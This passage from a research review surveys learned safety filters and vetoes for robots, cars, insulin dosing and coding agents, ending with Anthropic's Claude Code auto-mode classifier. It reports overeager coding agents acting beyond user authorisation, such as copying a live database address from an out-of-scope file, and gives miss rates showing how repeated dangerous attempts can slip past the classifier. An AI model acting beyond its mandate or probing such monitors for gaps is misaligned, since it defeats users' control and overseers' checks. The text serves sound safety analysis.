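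In a third task, the robot had to stack blocks in the order given by instructions such as "grasp the red cube". Every training block was a cube, so the filter could have fit the training data by following colour alone. With three blocks, the robot followed the order in 82% of trials with unseen colours, about as often as with familiar ones. With four blocks, it did so in 64% of trials with familiar colours and 44% with unseen ones.

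The researchers then gave the robot a cube and a cylinder of the same colour, so that only shape identified the correct one. The robot respected the order in 62% of trials. They conclude that the filter also uses shape, but the evidence is weak because picking between two blocks at random would be right about half the time.

All these tests used instructions to avoid an object or to grasp one. A new type of constraint, such as not tilting a full cup, would require training examples and a way to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text, could supply the labels. The most accurate of the 11 models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of failures in single images. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on such labels would learn to treat many failures as safe.

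### New tracks and different grip

A car's safe speed in a bend depends on the shape of the road and on how well its tyres grip. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that takes as inputs the track boundaries for the next 254 metres and a friction coefficient, which is higher when the tyres grip better. Training covered 27 tracks and coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0.

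The researchers then simulated 11 unseen tracks with a controller that, without the filter, left the track in every run. With the filter, the car never left the track at any of the six grip levels tested, as long as the filter received the correct grip coefficient. The car was also nearly as fast as with filters trained for the test tracks. A filter trained at only one grip level, 0.92, failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6. It also failed in about half the runs at the two highest levels, even though better grip should make the car easier to control.

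The filter needed to know the grip. When the true friction coefficient was 0.92, it tolerated input errors of about 0.10. The table shows the results of larger errors.

| Error in the coefficient | Runs in which the car left the track |
|---|---|
| 0.20 too low | 40% |
| 0.20 too high | 43% |
| 0.30 in either direction | About 90% |

The filter could be unsafe even when it assumed too little grip, because corrections designed for a slippery road could send the car off the track. On slippery roads, however, overestimating grip was much worse. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, 73% of runs failed when the estimate was 0.20 too high, compared with 17% when it was 0.20 too low.

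Sahin and colleagues also tested the filter on a full-size electric car. They told a professional driver to try to leave an oval course, and the filter kept the centre of the car within the boundaries in every session. It also worked with an autonomous racing controller on the oval and one other course. Neither course was in the training data for the version trained only on racing circuits. These results are strong evidence that the filter can handle new track shapes.

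The hardware tests provide less evidence about changes in grip, because all the sessions took place on dry pavement and the researchers did not try the larger errors that caused failures in simulation. They also trained the filter assuming that grip stays constant over its 12-second window. A patch of ice would break that assumption, and the car might reach the ice before any estimate of grip could change.

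### Unfamiliar patients

Differences between people can also change the dynamics in ways that no sensor measures directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied simulated diabetes patients, who respond differently from one another to insulin and food. An agent recommended insulin doses and meals. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose was between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

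The researchers trained agents with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Each agent learned from one patient, then treated nine others from the same group. For seven of the algorithms, the time glucose stayed in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points with the new patients, so an agent that learns to be safe with one patient can be much less safe with another. The eighth did slightly better with the new patients, but kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time for every patient.

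Kwon and colleagues then added a learned shield. For each action the agent is likely to take, the shield predicts how glucose would change over the next two hours, and it makes the agent less likely to choose actions predicted to be dangerous. The predictor combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighting them to match the patient's recent readings. To allow for errors, the shield acts when predicted glucose falls below 80, although the medical limit is 70.

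The table shows the average effect on time in range across the eight algorithms.

| Type of diabetes | Change in time in range |
|---|---|
| Type 1 | +4.5 points |
| Type 2 with insulin pump | +7.8 points |
| Type 2 without pump | +4.4 points |

The best agents gained up to 14 points. The shield did little for the weakest agents because it could only choose among the actions they proposed. In patients without a pump, it also made glucose levels more variable for three of the algorithms. A shield with fixed rules often worsened glucose control, since its large insulin doses could push glucose too low and its meals could then push it too high.

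The new patients were a harder test for the agents than for the shield, whose predictor had learned from data for every age group and could adjust to each patient. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the shield's predictions wrong, because its effects could not be predicted from recent readings. They also turn the predictive check off when current glucose is between 60 and 80, because small measurement errors made it overreact there. The agent therefore acts without this check in the range where glucose first becomes dangerously low.

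### Which kinds of novelty vetoes have handled

The experiments used different tasks and measures, so their error rates are not directly comparable, but differences in training variety help explain which filters worked in unfamiliar situations. In the table, errors are collisions or runs in which the car left the track.

| What changed | Variety in training | Errors, familiar | Errors, new |
|---|---|---|---|
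| Shape of track | 27 tracks | 0% | 0% |
| Body of robot | 4 robots | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Object to avoid, grabbing | 3 objects | 26% | 52% |
| Object to avoid, wiping | 3 objects | 38% | 56% |

Vetoes have handled new situations best when the surroundings changed but the dangers were already known. The track filter trained on many layouts and received the boundaries in a form that meant the same thing on every track. The lava blocker had to detect the danger from coloured squares and was less reliable, although its world was far simpler.

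Vetoes have handled changed dynamics when training covered the range of changes and the filter could measure or infer the current conditions. The car filter failed when it received the wrong value for grip, and the glucose shield depends on recent readings that reflect the patient's current state. Vetoes remain largely untested on sudden changes that the sensors don't detect. New robot bodies are an intermediate case, since the filter had information about each robot's shape but had trained on only four robots.

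Filters have worked on new examples of a known type of danger, such as a different forbidden region or, less reliably, a different object, but none of these experiments tested an entirely new type. Training on collisions does not teach a veto to block spills, unless its pretrained network happens to relate the two. Users can point out a new danger with an image or language instruction, but only after someone has recognised it.

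The largest gap in these experiments is new behaviour by the task policy, which was always a person, a fixed controller or an agent that had finished learning. The professional driver provided the hardest test by trying to defeat the filter, but a driver on a test track can make only a limited number of attempts, whereas the Road Runner agent had millions of frames in which to find a weakness. No experiment here combined such a long search with unfamiliar surroundings, where a veto is likely to have more weaknesses.

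## Using uncertainty to block unfamiliar actions or ask a human

A safety critic returns a risk score for any action, including one unlike anything in its training data. A score of 0.1 may rest on thousands of similar movements or on none, and the score alone does not show which. Some designers therefore estimate a second number, which is higher when less relevant data supports the score. The system then vetoes an action if either number is too high:

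$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \ge \tau_{\text{risk}} \quad \text{or} \quad u(s,a) \ge \tau_{u}$$

Here $Q_{\text{risk}}$ is the critic's score, $u$ is its epistemic uncertainty (which comes from a lack of data rather than from chance), and the two $\tau$ values are thresholds. *SEVI* applies this rule to a robot arm while the arm learns a task.

Suppose the arm in the block task proposes sliding the red block out sideways, which no training example contains. The critic scores the slide at 0.1, so a veto based on risk alone would allow it. With the second test, the recovery policy takes over because too little data supports the score.

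The risk test is still necessary because familiar actions can be dangerous too. *ThriftyDAgger* gives the example of a bottleneck, a part of the task that leaves little room for error. The robot may need help there even if it has passed through many times.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Vetoing an action whenever the network's own output is close to 50% is not enough, because a network's confidence can rise as inputs get farther from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

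Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. Moving far enough in one direction leads to a region that extends forever. There, each class's score changes by a fixed amount per unit of distance, so the gap between the top score and the rest keeps growing. Suppose the gap between "acceptable" and "catastrophic" is zero at the edge of a blocker's training data and grows by 0.5 per unit. The blocker then gives the action a 73% probability of being acceptable at 2 units from the edge, 99.3% at 10 units and 99.995% at 20 units, although it has no data at any of these distances. In another direction, it might give every action an equally high probability of being catastrophic.

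The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. However, Hein and colleagues found that similar methods could produce confident answers to meaningless images. When they also trained on noise images and penalised confident answers to them, confidence fell on noise and on unrelated kinds of photograph. In a blocker with two classes, this training would push the output for such images towards 50%, so a blocker with a strict threshold would block the action.

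### Measuring a lack of data

A useful measure of uncertainty must separate uncertainty from missing data, called epistemic uncertainty, from uncertainty due to chance. If a robot drops a slippery cup half the time, more recordings will make the 50% estimate more reliable, but they won't make the next attempt predictable. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) measured both kinds in image networks. With larger training sets, epistemic uncertainty shrank, while uncertainty due to chance stayed about the same. Epistemic uncertainty rose considerably on images unrelated to the training data.

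The most common measure is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights. Training pulls their answers together where there is data, but they can differ elsewhere, as they did to some extent in CoinRun. One way to remove the effect of chance is to compare the spread of the combined prediction with the average spread of the separate ones:

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

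Here $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. If two networks both give a block a 50% chance of falling, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If one gives a 100% chance and the other 0%, the combined prediction is still 50%, but each network's prediction has zero entropy, so $u$ is one bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

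Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network by running it repeatedly with different parts switched off at random. Evidential learning needs only one run. In *SEVI*, the critic outputs a risk estimate and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which give the epistemic uncertainty:

$$u = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

The ratio $\beta/(\alpha-1)$ estimates the random variation in the training target, and $\nu$ acts like a count of relevant examples. If the variation is 2 and $\nu$ is 4, the uncertainty is 0.5, above the 0.45 threshold for the paper's main robot task. If $\nu$ is 40, the uncertainty falls to 0.05. Training adds a penalty when the critic makes a large error but its outputs indicate strong evidence.

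But $\nu$ is another network output, not a count of stored examples, so it can also be wrong far from the data. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that evidential estimates of epistemic uncertainty are unreliable, partly because they do not vanish even with infinite data. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) adds that the estimates are relative rather than absolute, so 0.45 has no fixed meaning outside one network and task. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the technique to model users' clicks, cites a proof that perfect training would shrink the estimated distribution to a single point, but treats the method as a heuristic that can still work well in practice.

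*SEVI* offers some evidence that the heuristic works. The critic's uncertainty on separate recordings fell as its training data grew from 10% to 50% to 100% of 200 recordings from one kind of failure. But all the recordings came from the same region, so the test does not show how the estimate behaves in other regions.

The main argument for the evidential method is speed, but dropout or an ensemble would also have been fast enough for the robot. The evidential method took 2.6 milliseconds per decision on the robot, compared with 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for an ensemble. The robot made only ten decisions a second, which left 100 milliseconds for each.

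### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

UNISafe, the filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, adds ensemble disagreement to a latent safety filter. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy start from a simulated car whose world model was trained without recordings of the car entering a forbidden area. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that checked only the predicted state would have missed this jump, because that state was both familiar and safe. UNISafe therefore measures uncertainty about each transition, meaning a state and action together with their result.

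Five small networks (ten for the car) predict the next latent state, and the formula above measures their disagreement. UNISafe then changes the margin function, which is negative in failure states:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the ordinary margin, $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the scene looks like a failure or if $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The usual recursion passes this negative value back to earlier states, so the filter can turn the car away before it reaches the area where predictions are unreliable. The fallback policy also learns to prefer familiar escapes, so it does not rely on unrealistic predictions of a jump to safety.

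The researchers set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on familiar recordings, which guarantees a limit on how often the filter will mistake a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. Calibration gives no guarantee about the share of unfamiliar transitions the filter will detect, because nobody can collect a representative sample of them.

In one test, the car's world model trained on 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe still correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, because the failure area was also the unfamiliar area. A filter that scored how familiar the predicted state looked, without considering the action, identified only 56% of unsafe states. When the researchers raised UNISafe's threshold by 0.3, it identified only 43% of unsafe states.

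They then simulated a robot arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 attempts for each filter. The table includes a version that used total uncertainty, which combines uncertainty from missing data with uncertainty from chance.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
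| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and succeeded slightly more often than the ordinary filter, but it replaced about five times as many actions. The version that also reacted to randomness was a little safer and far less useful. Pessimistic training alone was a poor substitute for an uncertainty estimate in this task, where two filters that relied on it failed in 33% and 41% of attempts.

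For the real Jenga tower, the researchers trained UNISafe on 720 recordings, only 90 of which ended in a collapse. When they replayed the movements from 50 collapses, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the ordinary filter did. It also let a human operator tilt a block and work it loose, which takes delicate but familiar movements. The researchers warn that a prediction can be wrong even in familiar conditions, and that the method assumes a familiar starting point with no visual distractions.

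### When all the networks make the same mistake

Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a reason why the networks may make similar errors in the recurrent type of world model that UNISafe uses. They trained such models on four simulated tasks and had them predict 50 steps ahead. Predictions that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The ensemble's disagreement then fell, although the predicted movement was still far from what the simulator produced. A model that predicted positions and speeds directly, without a latent state, became unstable instead, and its disagreement stayed high.

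Berger and colleagues found that disagreement was still a good guide to the reliability of a single step. This partly protects UNISafe, because its recursion scores a path by its worst moment, so one very uncertain step marks the whole path as unsafe. But a path that drifts from reality through many small errors, none above the threshold, could still pass.

In the slippery-road test by Cao and Bansal, the networks made the same error, probably because the images and steering commands were familiar and only their effect had changed. Cao and Bansal also tested the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, which adjusts its switching threshold when the safety value differs from its training target. This mismatch signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. The safety value and its target came from the same faulty world model,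 so they matched while the car headed for a crash.

Their own filter instead becomes more conservative when its predictions don't match new camera images. Recent prediction errors set a radius around the next predicted latent state, up to a calibrated maximum, and the filter evaluates safety at the least safe state within that radius. The radius starts at the maximum because there are no recent errors yet.

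Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error will exceed the radius. With their settings for a simulated arm, the limit for an episode of $T$ steps is

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

with a probability of at least 95%. In an episode of 100 steps, the error could therefore exceed the radius on up to 47% of them without breaking the guarantee. The limit also concerns prediction errors, not accidents, and like other calibrated guarantees it may fail once the filter's own interventions change which states the robot reaches. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

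When Cao and Bansal disturbed the simulated arm's world model, for example by delaying its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but often because it stalled. The models in its ensemble disagreed so often in this more complex scene that the fallback policy kept taking over, which led to more unfamiliar states and further interventions. Cao and Bansal's adaptive filter allowed more failures but completed the task more often, because it did not treat unfamiliarity itself as a danger.

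*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) tries another way to reduce excess caution. Its filter judges each action by its worst plausible outcome and ignores implausible ones. In one simulation, a car's steering sometimes reverses, so a right turn could send it left into an obstacle, whereas driving straight is safe either way. A filter that considered every latent state near the prediction might include states in which the straight-driving car swerves, and so block a safe action. On a real robot arm, the new method cut failures from 44% to 13%. It learns which outcomes are plausible from recordings, so it is better suited to hidden conditions that varied during training, such as the amount of oil on a spatula, than to dangers that nobody recorded.

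### SEVI on a real robot

*SEVI* tested the combined rule during learning, when the task policy's behaviour keeps changing. A robot arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot on a motherboard without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Before training, people used remote control to steer the arm out of 200 near-failures, and the recovery policy learned from the recordings. The researchers set the two thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, then left them unchanged.

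The researchers trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions, counted unsafe events during each session, and then tested the final policy 50 times. The older critic in the table estimates risk as SQRL does and used the same recovery policy as SEVI, so the comparison isolates the effect of the critic and its trigger.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
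| No safety mechanism | 56 | 0.71 |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 0.70 |
| Older critic, risk only | 35 | 0.68 |
| SEVI's critic, risk only | 32 | 0.66 |
| SEVI's critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 0.83 |

The new critic was hardly better than the old one when both used risk alone. Nearly all the improvement came from adding the uncertainty trigger, and this improvement was large compared with the variation between sessions. The robot still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. In two simulated tasks, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% and 13% compared with the older critic.

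Across all three tasks, the rule combining risk and uncertainty led to 24% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31% fewer than uncertainty alone, so uncertainty could not replace the risk score.

A separate test measured how well each critic predicted which attempts would become unsafe. The researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables for the shifted condition. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe attempts a critic detects and the share of safe attempts it passes, so random guessing scores 0.5.

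| USB task | Unsafe attempts detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older critic, familiar | 58% | 19% | 0.70 |
| SEVI, familiar | 82% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Older critic, shifted | 51% | 35% | 0.58 |
| SEVI, shifted | 57% | 9% | 0.74 |

Under shift, SEVI had much better balanced accuracy than the older critic, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. It detected only six percentage points more of the unsafe attempts. The lower number of false alarms is odd, because adding a second reason to intervene can only produce more alarms if everything else stays the same. SEVI's risk-only version had a false-alarm rate of 36%, so the combined version must have differed in some other way, probably in its risk threshold.

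SEVI detected 82% of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions, but only 57% with a few distracting objects and moved cables, even though the uncertainty trigger is meant for such situations. In a simulated task with a nut and a peg, it detected only 48% when conditions changed. These changes are fairly mild, so the results give little reason to rely on the trigger when a danger is entirely new.

### Caution that prevents learning

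Even with a perfect uncertainty estimate, an agent with this kind of veto may never discover that a new action is safe. The system vetoes the sideways slide because it has no data about that action, and the veto prevents it from collecting any. The slide therefore stays unfamiliar, even if it is the safest way to remove the block.

Researchers who want an agent to explore use the same measure in the opposite way, rewarding it for choosing actions on which the networks disagree. UNISafe suggests doing this to improve the world model. This works well in a simulator, but on a real robot it means deliberately trying the actions whose results are hardest to predict.

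*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dilemma to a choice between two untried actions. One leads permanently to a state called Heaven, where reward is high, and the other leads permanently to Hell, where reward is low. An agent that avoids both actions gains nothing, but an agent that tries one risks getting stuck in Hell, because it can't tell the actions apart without more information.

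A person who knows the environment can supply that information without anyone trying the actions. If the robot asks before sliding the block, the answer gives it an example of what to do in an unfamiliar state, which makes that state more familiar. *ThriftyDAgger* also has the robot ask when it is likely to get stuck, measuring risk as 1 minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task. The remaining question is whether such an agent can stay safe while asking less and less often.

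### When asking is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied this mathematically in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). At each of $T$ steps, an agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability $\mu_t$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never sees these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

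The chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the probabilities at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of surviving minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m(x_t)$ is the mentor's action and $y_t$ is the agent's. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the regret equals the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question to approach zero as runs get longer.

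The agent needs some way to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that the right action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The constant $L$ limits how quickly safety can change as situations become less similar.

Their first theorem shows that this is not enough. For any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems in which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly does not survive even though the mentor certainly would.

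The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each has its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 90% of the sections never receive a question. There the agent can only guess between two actions, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each is nearly harmless, with an average chance of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about

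$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000} \approx 0.00001.$$

This agent could have protected itself by asking once in every section, which would take only 1% of the steps. But any such plan fails on some longer run with more sections. The theorem means that, without further assumptions about the mentor, nobody can guarantee that an agent that rarely asks will be safe. It is about the worst case, so some agents that rarely ask may still avoid catastrophe.

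### When the agent can stop asking

The extra assumption is that the agent knows a class of possible policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn, meaning that it has a finite dimension. One measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of situations to which the class can assign actions in every possible combination. For example, the class of rules that shut a machine down above some fixed temperature has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule in it shuts the machine down at 60°C but lets it run at 80°C. The sections in the first theorem have no such pattern, and their dimension grows without limit as the run gets longer.

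If the class has a finite VC dimension, the theorem also requires the situations to be somewhat spread out, so that an opponent cannot keep choosing the exact points where the agent is unsure. It does not require this if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure based on how many mistakes an opponent could force.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. On a small, random share of steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently. On other steps, it picks a candidate according to the weights and takes that candidate's proposed action only if the mentor has chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation before. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one, because under local generalisation an action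 the mentor chose in a similar situation cannot be much more dangerous than the right one.

Plaut and colleagues prove that this algorithm's regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. The check has the same form as the uncertainty trigger in *SEVI*, except that the algorithm asks a person instead of switching to a recovery policy.

This result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. The 2025 paper extends it to agents that must also earn reward when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. The agent and the mentor start from the same state but then act separately, so an agent stuck in Hell is still compared with a mentor who may have avoided it. The paper proves that the average reward the agent loses per step, compared with the mentor, approaches zero, and so does the rate at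 which it asks for help.

The proof splits the lost reward into losses from worse actions and losses from reaching worse states. It now applies local generalisation to what happens next, to show that the agent's path stays close to the kind the mentor would take. An agent that reliably avoids irreparable errors therefore ends up in states about as good as the mentor's.

The guaranteed improvement is very slow. In the 2025 paper, the upper bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in the run and $n$ is the number of variables that describe a situation. The table shows how long a run must be before this bound falls to 10%, ignoring constant factors.

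| Variables | Steps | Time at 10 steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 100 million | 4 months |
| 10 | 10²² | About 30 trillion years |

The arm in *SEVI* receives 19 numbers and two camera images. A real agent might do much better than this worst-case limit, especially if it started with recorded data, which the paper suggests as a way to avoid asking questions across the whole space. For a robot with cameras, though, the theorem shows that the robot can in principle ask less and less often, but gives almost no indication of how long that would take.

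### Do real overseers meet the assumptions?

The guarantees are relative to the mentor, so a safe agent needs a mentor who almost never causes a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications without such a mentor. A good surgeon or driver may come close to this standard in ordinary conditions, but the agent asks for help mainly in unusual situations, where people also have the least experience. The theorems do not account for a mentor who is as unsure what to do as the agent.

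The mentor must also answer every question before the agent acts, which is realistic for a system that can wait, such as one that recommends a treatment. The robot arm's operator needed about two seconds to react, so waiting is realistic there only if the arm can stop safely in the meantime. A car on ice can't stop while it waits for an answer, so it would have to detect the problem early enough to get one in time.

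The theorems assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same situation, but human overseers get tired, change their minds and differ in how much risk they accept. If two people take turns, the agent may learn a mixture of their policies that matches neither. The agent must also know in advance a class of policies that includes the mentor's. This is reasonable if the mentor is enforcing a temperature limit, but nobody can list the rules that a nurse or an experienced driver might be following.

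Local generalisation is plausible for many physical tasks, though it can fail at sharp boundaries. Plaut and colleagues give the example of an X-ray on which a 3.1 mm spot is much more worrying than a 3 mm one. They reply that a better description of the two spots would place them further apart, and that the agent does not need this description as long as it can measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

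That requirement is the hardest to meet. The 2025 paper compares it to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which it calls a major open problem. The paper also assumes that the agent can observe the full state. Neither assumption held for the maze filter whose encoder left out the block, since a dangerous scene and a safe one looked identical to it. An agent with that encoder could not tell when to ask. An agent relying on SEVI's critic, which missed 43% of unsafe attempts after some cables had moved, would also often fail to ask.

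## Classifiers that block the actions of language model agents

A language model agent does a job on a computer by issuing commands and reading the results. Its task policy is a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex mostly use shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Other agents click buttons and fill in forms on websites.

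A classifier that vetoes a coding agent's commands has to assess what the user has authorised as well as what each command will do. Deleting a folder may be exactly what the user wanted, whereas toppling a block is a failure no matter who asked for the movement. Saunders and colleagues counted an action as catastrophic only if it was unacceptable under any circumstances, and few shell commands meet that definition.

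### Danger that depends on permission

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls an agent overeager if it takes steps towards its goal that the user never approved. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. This makes tests hard to design, because a test that lists the limits only measures whether the agent can match its actions to the list. *SNARE* (2026) varies whether the instructions permit, forbid or don't mention a risky step. In one run, Claude Code read the files it needed for a database change, then opened a settings file outside the task's scope and copied the address of a live database into its work.

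*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines the user's effective mandate as whatever a reasonable user would think they had authorised. It gives separate scores for how far an agent exceeded this mandate and how serious the unauthorised actions were. Deleting a customer database counts against the agent only if the user did not ask for it.

Because these agents act through text, designers can also build the veto by describing the rules in words and having a general language model apply them, without collecting a labelled training set. Covering a new danger may take only one more sentence. The model's general training covers far more commands than a few hours of human interventions could, but designers still have to test how well it applies the rules in unusual cases.

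### How auto mode works

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic was concerned that people stop reading such requests carefully. Some users avoided the requests by switching off all checks.

Auto mode puts a classifier in the place of the human approver, as the Pong experiment did. Unlike the Pong blocker, this classifier did not learn from human interventions. It was a general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, following a long written prompt, and Anthropic tested it on actions that people had denied. The system works as follows:

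1. Fixed rules allow routine actions, such as reading and searching files, without a check.
2. For actions with more potential for harm, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, including the proposed one. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands.
3. In a fast first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the agent carries it out.
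4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier processes the same input again and reasons in writing before it answers. The system blocks the action only if this second stage flags it too.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a way around the decision.
6. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, the system hands over to a person. If no person can be asked, the session ends.

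The prompt has more than twenty blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services, and interfering with shared systems. Users can add rules and list the services they trust. Under the prompt's consent rules, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

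Anthropic left out the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to allow a bad action. It left out command output because a file or web page can contain planted instructions (prompt injection). A separate program scans that output and warns the agent about anything suspicious. When Anthropic included both kinds of text, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job number that the agent looked up from one it made up.

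Refusals affect the agent's behaviour for the rest of the session but do not retrain its network, so the agent does not go through the long search in which the Road Runner agent found gaps in its blocker. It could go through such a search if developers trained it by reinforcement learning with the classifier switched on.

### Misses, needless blocks and base rates

Anthropic used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions to measure how often the classifier blocked actions needlessly. To measure how often it missed actions it should have blocked, Anthropic used 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

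| | Needless blocks | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it cannot reduce misses. It removed about 95% of the needless blocks but raised the miss rate for overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. That range may be optimistic, because Anthropic also used these actions to tune the first stage. The set also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee denied or somebody later flagged.

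What these rates mean in practice depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

| | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 9 of 10 | About 850 | 1% |
| Both stages | About 8 of 10 | About 40 | 17% |

The second stage lets through about one more dangerous action and prevents about 810 needless blocks. Five out of six blocks are still mistakes, because harmless actions are much more common than dangerous ones. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 98% of blocks would be mistakes.

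The low rate of needless blocks also makes the limit of 20 refusals workable. If needless blocks occur independently, an agent reaches 20 after an average of 5,000 harmless actions with both stages, but after only about 235 with the first stage alone. The limit of three in a row matters more for an agent that keeps trying something dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three does.

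In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might recognise that a command would overwrite a project's shared history, but treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt and found no fix that was worth its side effects. Better sensors or more examples of accidents may help a robot's veto, which usually fails because it does not detect the danger, but they would not help the classifier determine what a user meant a vague request to cover.

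### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, the agent had to cancel an old job on a computing cluster where other jobs had similar names. A fixed policy determined which jobs, files or services each request covered.

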